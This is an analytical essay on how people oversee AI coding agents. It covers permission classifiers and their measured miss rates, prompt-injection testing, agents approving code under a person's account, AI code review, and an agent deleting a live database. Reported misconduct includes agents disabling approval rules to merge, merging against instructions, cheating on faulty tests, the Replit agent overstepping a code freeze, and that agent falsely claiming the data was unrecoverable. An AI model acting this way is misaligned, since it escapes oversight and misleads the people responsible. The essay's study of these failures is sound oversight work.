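Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a task. The company thinks the high approval rate for individual requests means many people are clicking through by reflex.

The rate alone doesn't prove this. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97. Users also object to plans for reasons unrelated to danger. The programmer with the checkout bug might reject a plan to rewrite the whole discount system because she wanted a small fix. Still, the contrast suggests that people will say no when they are asked once per task about something they have a view on.

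Settings are better evidence of fatigue because they record what people did to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to auto mode is to let the agent act without any check.

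People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

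That is plausible, although experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks that need more correction. But interrupting an agent and approving its actions guard against different problems. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping something dangerous is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists. Someone watching can easily redirect an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong fix, but is unlikely to stop a command that takes one second to delete last week's orders.

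Anthropic used these findings to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, which it said would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It preferred to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. It also counted Claude's pauses as a form of oversight, since on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode weakens that safeguard because, according to Anthropic's current documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them.

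### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all users on July 10. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions skip the classifier, which checks only the riskier ones.

Suppose the programmer hands the double-discount bug to an agent in auto mode. It first searches the repository and reads the checkout files. The tools for this run immediately because they can't change anything and are on a fixed allowlist. Commands she has already allowed with a narrow rule, such as one for running the tests, also run immediately. Auto mode suspends her broader rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

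Next the agent edits two files. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without a check, since people can review them in the repository's history.

Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the laptop. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, an AI model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "block", the second stage checks the action again using step-by-step reasoning, which overturns most false alarms. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower and more expensive second stage seldom runs.

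The classifier has to determine whether the user authorized the action, not just whether it relates to her goal. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

To make that judgment, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward approval. These omissions also leave the classifier with less information. In the deleted-orders case, if the clean-up script was already in the repository, the classifier would probably receive the script's name without the lines that delete the orders.

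A separate scan checks files, web pages and command output for prompt injection, which is instructions planted by an attacker to hijack the agent. If the scan finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text. An attack therefore has to get past the scan and mislead the agent into producing a command that the classifier, which doesn't receive the planted text, will accept.

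When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return, so somebody must be there to answer them. In the March design, an unattended run ended at that point. In the current version, according to Anthropic, the agent keeps working, but the blocked action still does not run. This suits overnight jobs, but somebody should probably check an agent that has been blocked 20 times before it continues.

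### The error rates of March 2026

The classifier can mistakenly block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

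The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. That trade is reasonable for someone editing a help page, where a false alarm mainly wastes time, but worse for someone whose agent can reach the payment database.

The classifier missed about nine of 52 cases, a small sample that is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the figures may not describe the current version.

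In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", and the agent might try a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

If a user states a limit, such as "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block that action. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

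Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. The classifier stops about eight of those but also blocks 40 harmless actions, so five blocks in six are false alarms. Users can review blocked actions and approve one for a retry, and after enough false alarms they may do so without much thought.

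*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the business software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false-positive rate, false alarms alone would cause at least one denial in about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions. Gusto would have to check what the classifier blocked to know how much of it was dangerous.

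### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in any case.

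The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people rejected only six that it would have allowed. From these counts one can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
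| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

The gain is smaller than one would expect from the two error rates. If people had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped six, or 5%, while rejecting 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and the classifier to recognize, so a company can't assume that two checks make independent mistakes, even when one is human.

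The value of six extra catches depends on how much time the prompts take and how much damage the mistakes would have done. Suppose each session has 50 prompts and a person spends ten seconds on each. Reviewing all 1,053 sessions would take 146 hours, or about 24 hours for each additional dangerous command caught. That might be time well spent if the command would have erased a production database. But every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one real session in 100 did, each extra catch would take about 2,400 hours.

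The calculation also assumes that the person can block more actions but cannot overrule the classifier's blocks. If a tester's approval had overruled the classifier, only 137 of its 937 blocks would have stood. Real users can also approve blocked actions, though someone who gets a rare warning with a reason attached will probably check more carefully than someone answering a routine prompt.

### Why the testers did so badly

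People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the decline that Brandwine described at Amazon.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, however. Even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not have made them good reviewers. The drop may also be partly due to who reached the later prompts. Someone who approves everything unread gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them, so careless testers may have made up more of the later group.

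A better explanation for the low starting rate may be that mistakes had no consequences for the testers. An engineer who will have to restore the orders herself has a reason to read a command that could delete them. She is also more likely to recognize the name of her company's production database, while a tester in an unfamiliar environment may not know which resources matter. People would probably do better on their own systems, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

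The choice of commands may have favored the classifier. All of them were clearly dangerous, but the classifier's harder cases in March were ones in which the agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had meant. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 17% of the real cases. Different commands and a newer classifier make those rates hard to compare, but the 11% is a poor guide to what an engineer should expect at work. The experiment also gives no false positive rate for either side, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

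Anthropic funded the study and had a product decision that depended on it, which is a reason to replicate it. But it published counts detailed enough to show what a person adds. These objections do not easily explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, since people would still catch only 54% if working on their own systems made them four times as good.

A company could repeat the test on its own engineers, much as many companies send staff fake phishing emails. With the engineers' general consent, it would occasionally show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous request at a random point in their normal work and record whether they approve it. It should also count how often they reject ordinary requests, to distinguish good judgment from a habit of refusing.

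### Results outside the experiment

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

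These people were doing their own work, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But it covers only flagged sessions, and sessions in the two modes may not be flagged equally often. Suppose the safety systems flag one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000. Seriously harmful sessions would then number 63 per million with manual approval and 72 per million in auto mode, the reverse of the published ranking. Anthropic could show which mode is safer by publishing harm per session or per action. Counting by action might favor auto mode, because its sessions tend to run longer.

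Two outside firms attacked the classifier directly. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had kept secret, so the improvement extended beyond known examples.

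Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex show more clearly what an automated approver can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer, a reduction of more than two thirds.

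The case for speed is less well tested. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, which saves time for people who had to stay at their desks to answer prompts. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, but engineers who chose auto mode early may have had the most work to delegate. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the extra pull requests would lengthen the queue for code review.

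Anthropic could make a fairer comparison by using the same design as Chen and Stratton. It changed the default for Team plans in August and for Enterprise plans later, so Enterprise customers could serve as the comparison group until their own default changed.

### Developers' own accounts of approval

The survey by Wu and colleagues covers ordinary work, but it measures habits rather than how many dangerous commands people catch. Its 203 respondents answered in August and September 2026 and had used agents for a median of 12 months. They lived in 25 countries, with nearly two thirds of respondents in the United States. About 79% used Claude Code.

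Their most common safeguard, reported by 63%, was asking for approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% of all respondents often approved at least one of the survey's seven types of action without looking closely. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible, so these approvals weren't necessarily mistakes. But a company can't assume its agents are carefully supervised just because they ask for permission.

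Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. People who know the tools well may have moved from approving actions to watching the agent, as Anthropic found in its February study. But the result gives little support to the idea that training on agent risks would fix approval habits by itself.

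Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven action types. If these answers are accurate, prompts get less attention where a mistake could do the most damage.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy developers gave an agent, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Two engineers on the same team might therefore give an agent very different freedom over the same deployment. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions need approval instead of leaving this to each person.

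Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Those who found handling approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to admit approving code they did not fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.22) and does not establish whether one causes the other. If approval requests do take attention away from code review, removing the routine ones could help people review code better.

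When the researchers asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59% asked for an agent that works within limits, shows what it does, or makes mistakes that people can undo. Auto mode mainly provides limits. Companies can also use logs, and since October 15, Anthropic has let them record the classifier's verdict on each action separately from decisions made by fixed rules. Undoing a mistake can still be hard if the agent changed something outside the repository.

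### Enterprise defaults and production systems

Auto mode is now the default for enterprise customers of Claude Code as well. Anthropic made it the default on Pro, Max and Team plans in August, but left it optional for Enterprise plans and for companies that reach Claude through cloud providers so that administrators could review the change. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, still listed Manual as the starting mode on Enterprise plans.

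According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Sessions in organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode instead. The change came before October 16, when Anthropic released a later version. Enterprise administrators were still due to receive an email before their default changes, according to a notice dated October 22, but the notice concerned most Claude apps and may not refer to these sessions.

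If an enterprise has not set a starting mode, its engineers therefore probably start in auto mode already. Administrators can choose another starting mode or disable auto mode. They can also keep auto mode and add rules that still force a prompt for particular commands.

By default, auto mode lets an agent push changes to any ordinary branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, though it blocks production deployments, database migrations and the merging of pull requests that no person has approved. The March version blocked direct pushes to the main branch because it treated them as a way of bypassing review. A change pushed directly to the main branch needs no pull request, so nobody has to review it unless the repository's own rules require it. A company that relies on code review should enforce it with a merge gate in the repository and not count on auto mode.

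Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In one experiment, however, people caught just 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense only if people reviewing production changes pay more attention than the testers did, which is likely when they get few such requests and know the system.

Some of the customers Anthropic presents as success stories already work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that when a session touches production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests for him, so that he can read each review before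 it goes out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto gives its agents narrow permissions, so these limits hold even when the classifier and the person both make a mistake.

Saving prompts for production would also cut their number from perhaps a hundred a day to two or three. Whether people would then read them properly is uncertain. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that attention falls as requests accumulate, but leave this to future research. Given the testers' 17% at the start of a session, fewer prompts may not be enough. A prompt that named the database and showed how many orders the command would delete would give the engineer more information than the command alone.

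## Approvals when agents both write and review the code

A merge gate that requires a second person's approval enforces what auditors call separation of duties, meaning that the author of a change must not be its only approver. The rule catches honest mistakes, and it makes fraud harder because a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice. Auditors rarely watch reviews, so they rely on the approval record, which on GitHub consists of the reviewer's account, the version of the code, the decision and the time.

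That record is good evidence only if each account represents a person. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) counted 248,641 agent-written pull requests on public GitHub that an AI had reviewed, and in 208,145 of them the same product wrote and reviewed the code. These were only 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they identified, and people may also have reviewed many of them. Agents may review their own code more often inside companies, since 47% of LeadDev's respondents said their companies relied on this.

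### Agents approving through a person's account

Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that analyzes borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the startup's technical lead, compares GitHub's records of 786 merged pull requests with transcripts of the agent sessions behind them.

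Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. Some wrote code, and another reviewed pull requests from the company's two other engineers and submitted approvals in his name. Those engineers also used agents under their own accounts, and no agent had an account of its own.

From October 3, the company enforced a rule that every change to the main version of the code needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 changes merged by October 16, excluding routine updates by a bot, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account, and 57 of those changes also showed signs of an agent's work.

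Manji could not trace any of the 71 approvals to a person's decision. He had made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and had left others to agents, but he kept no record of which were which. A person may therefore have looked at some of the 71 changes, but nobody can now show this for any of them.

The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, which is better evidence but still ambiguous. One engineer told Manji that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. The engineer's decision was based largely on what the agents had noticed. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines to check this account against, and because he is their manager, they had a reason to describe their reviews favorably.

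The approval record can also omit a reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

### Approvals for an earlier version

An approval applies to one version of a change. If an agent edits a checkout fix after a reviewer approves it, the approval no longer covers the code the shop will merge. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes, and at Bashi it did so 106 times in under three weeks. Reviewers approved the new version before the merge in 83 of the 84 affected pull requests.

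This protection covered only the main and production branches. Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight. On October 14 an agent merged the top seven in 58 seconds, each into the one below it. Each merge changed the pull request below, so six of the seven were merged on approvals given to an earlier version. Their tests started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

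The combined change needed a new approval and a new test run before any of this code reached the main version, and it got both. But it came to 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and the record can't show whether the engineer read it as a whole or relied on having seen the parts. An auditor who only counted approvals would also include the six outdated ones.

The agents could turn off the approval requirement, which was a bigger weakness. Manji's account had administrator rights, so his agents had them too. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. In the five days before October 3, 18 of 59 merges went through without a valid approval, and four of those never got one. The team had deliberately made exceptions for most of these merges, largely for an emergency security repair. But in August an agent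 had merged two pull requests despite written instructions to do research and take no action.

### What an auditor could conclude

SOC 2 does not require two-person review. According to Manji, under CC8.1, its criterion for changes, a company should authorize, test and approve them in a controlled way, and Bashi chose its approval records as the evidence. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where he expects an auditor to test them. The auditor would see the technical lead's approvals and have no reason to doubt them.

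| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account and time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did they approve the merged version? | The version each approval names | How closely anyone read a combined change |
| Did the tests pass first? | Start, finish and result of each run | What the required test covered at the time |
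| Did anything bypass the gate? | The current settings | Earlier settings, without an audit log |

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of named people. Agents could still comment and merge, but only people could change the gate's settings. He also wants companies to log every change to those settings and regularly recheck that each merged version had an approval and a passing test before merging. He says reviewers whose approval depends on a condition should request changes instead. He warns that an agent's note reporting its owner's decision is not independent evidence, because the agent could write it whether or not the owner had made that decision.

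These precautions are sensible, but Bashi had adopted almost none of them when he wrote, and no auditor had assessed the case. They would show who had accepted responsibility for the code, although they would not make anyone read it. They would also let a company rely openly on AI approval where it thinks that is enough. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval is more honest than an agent approving under a person's name, because an auditor can see that an AI gave the approval and ask whether that was adequate.

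### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read the code

Manji's engineers could have read every line given the time. That was never realistic for the woman studied in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026), who had no formal training in software engineering. She used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

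She continued to decide what the software should do and which customer data it could access. She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The change then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the first agent's conversation. She tried the result on a private copy of the platform, and nothing went live without her approval. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents from accessing production data. For hard decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question separately and compared their answers.

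She also had faults recreated to see whether the tests would fail, telling the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The researchers found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items on four outside lists of security requirements and common weaknesses. That is a good result for someone without training, but a check for a weakness does not prove that the platform is free of it.

Trying out a page worked well for features she could see. The worst failures occurred in things she could only learn about from other software:

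- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 12 of 100 checks stop running and 86 of the other 88 pass, such a report shows 98%, although only 86% of the checks have passed.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

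More reviewing agents might not have prevented these failures, because a reviewer that reads the same misleading report would probably reach the same conclusion. Restoring a backup and checking the data would have been a better test. The repair incident also shows why a monitor that can only raise an alarm is safer than one that can act on its own mistake.

The findings are hard to generalize because they come from one operator and one platform. Ferris and Bonilla did not compare the platform's defects with those of conventionally reviewed software or assess whether it complied with health-privacy law. The operator helped create the process she described, so her account may be too favorable. The case shows that someone can run a working platform this way, but not that it is safe to do so. Similar monitoring failures probably occur elsewhere, since professional teams also depend on backups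 and automated checks that they seldom inspect by hand.

### The argument for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that professional teams should stop requiring human review of most changes. Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. He thinks agents can serve all four more cheaply because they can compare a change with the whole test suite and its history, and can write an explanation on request.

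He thinks human review of agents' code delays work and provides little assurance, because reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. As agents improve, reviewers find fewer defects, but their time costs as much as before. He would therefore have an independent agent approve routine changes, and leave people to approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

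Those exceptions could cover much of what matters most at a bank or a hospital, so his position is closer to many engineers' position than his title suggests. His evidence is also indirect, because he relies heavily on agents' success at fixing reported bugs, while a reviewer has to notice bugs that nobody has reported. An agent can explain a change to the team, but only people who read the explanation learn anything, and the students who let an agent write their code understood less of that code.

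Monperrus responds to concerns about accountability by arguing that companies can govern an agent's approval like any other automated check and have people decide the cases the agent marks as risky or uncertain. This depends on the agent recognizing those cases, and he concedes that a model may silently approve a change that an unsure person would have questioned.

### How many defects AI reviewers catch

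Studies published since his paper test his claim about defects more directly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the other half later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original pull requests and counted a bug as caught if it was among a reviewer's top five findings. The best, Claude Opus 5, did as follows:

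| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The figures for human reviewers result from how the researchers chose the bugs, so they don't measure how good the reviewers are. The AI's miss rate is more useful, because it missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Keeping human reviewers alongside the AI would therefore raise the share of bugs caught by about 16 percentage points on a team whose reviewers catch 80% of bugs, but by only about four points on a team whose reviewers catch 20%, so Monperrus's case is strongest where human review has already become a formality.

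Progress has been fast. The best model of February 2026 caught only 47.7% of the bugs. But performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large company repositories, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff and reviewers needed to know more about the project. Results are therefore likely to be worse on a company's own code than on open-source projects.

AI reviewers have more trouble catching subtler mistakes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Even at the best setting, the AI reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong patches. They rejected few good ones, with 27 false alarms in 315 reviews.

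Such a reviewer is useful but still lets many wrong patches through. Suppose one in six patches that pass the tests is wrong, and the reviewer accepts 45% of those and 91% of the good ones. About 9% of accepted patches would then be wrong, compared with 17% without review. The true figure may be lower, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required what the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues include developers of an AI review tool, who had little commercial reason to make such tools look bad.

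Results also depend heavily on the reviewer. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems caught about a third of known defects, but the models were older and worked from the diff, and they could not run the code. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges a reviewer by how helpful its comments seem could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

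AI reviewers may be weakest on the instruction files that tell agents how to behave in a repository. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that three leading agents raised only 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns that people raised about such files. In several cases, the reviewing agent obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. Tests cannot determine whether an instruction is wise, so a person should review these files even if agents review the code.

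### Whether a second AI is an independent check

Monperrus acknowledges that coding and reviewing agents from the same model family may have the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) calls them "two samples from the same prior". They were trained on similar data, so a pattern that looks right to one will tend to look right to the other. Without a separate description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is internally consistent.

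The effect can be large. If two reviewers each miss a share m of defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

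Monperrus's remedy is to use several reviewers, perhaps built on different models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On code alone, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on a score that also penalizes false alarms.

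The study was small, and because its errors were planted, it can't settle whether a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. A better experiment would collect real bugs from several models' code and have each model review all of them, to see whether it misses more of its own.

Some evidence suggests that models do not simply favor their own work. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's more often than other judges did, but the preference disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style. Even without such a bias, a reviewing model could still misinterpret a discount rule in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

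Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent reviews either. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models from five companies review 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all eight would miss even one flaw would have been about 5%. But all eight missed 23, presumably because some flaws are hard for every current model to find. A company gains more independence by adding a different kind of check, such as tests based on a specification that the code's author did not write, or review by a person who knows what customers expect.

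### When agents copy accepted cheating

Mistaken approvals can also influence later work if agents learn from what a team has accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent runs. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

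Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. "Accepted" meant that the code had passed the visible tests, and no reviewer had approved it.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 cheats. It did far better than the reviewers in the study by Shen and colleagues, probably because code that returns one expected answer for one test breaks an explicit rule and is easy to recognize. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

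The experiment does not show that AI reviewers will approve cheating or conspire with the agents that wrote the code, and it included no human reviewers for comparison. Most of the runs used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents at an ordinary company would copy a bad change.

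It does give companies a reason to correct a mistaken approval quickly and visibly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings worked better if they came before any acceptance. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

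## Widening an agent's permissions in stages

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds and runs software from a description. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze". In a July 18 post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin made the loss public and dated it to the previous day.

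The agent also had a written directive to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Afterwards it falsely told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, including the database. Vanlightly recounts on his blog that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive apologized, and in response the company separated databases and made rollbacks safer.

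The freeze and the directive were both instructions, and the agent could still delete the database while they were in force. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), an article about Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's product for running live systems, makes the general point that a prompt can tell an agent what to do but can't guarantee that it will comply. If an enforced limit gives the agent access only to a development database, the agent can delete every table in it without affecting customers.

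Separating the databases limits the damage an agent can do, and a rollback makes that damage easier to repair. Neither depends on the agent following orders. But a rollback discards everything that happened after the checkpoint, so an online shop that went back to last night's checkpoint would lose this morning's orders. The agent's false answer about recovery also gives companies good reason to test in advance what they can undo, by restoring a backup.

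Companies can therefore adjust how often an agent asks for approval separately from what it is able to do. Lens' *Autonomy Levels*, part of the documentation for a tool that manages servers, describes a setting for each. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent with a read-only policy still can't change anything, even though it doesn't ask before trying.

### Amazon's triage agent

Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms from the service that connects Kiro's users to AI models, a job that rarely requires the agent to change anything. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, describes how the agent does this in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026).

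When an alarm fires, monitoring software opens a ticket, and another program starts an agent session for it. The agent searches an index of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation, and opens the one that fits. It queries logs and other records, using each result to rule out explanations and choose the next query. Then it posts a diagnosis on the ticket, with a recommended next step and a link from each claim to the query that supports it. The engineer on call reads the diagnosis and decides what to do.

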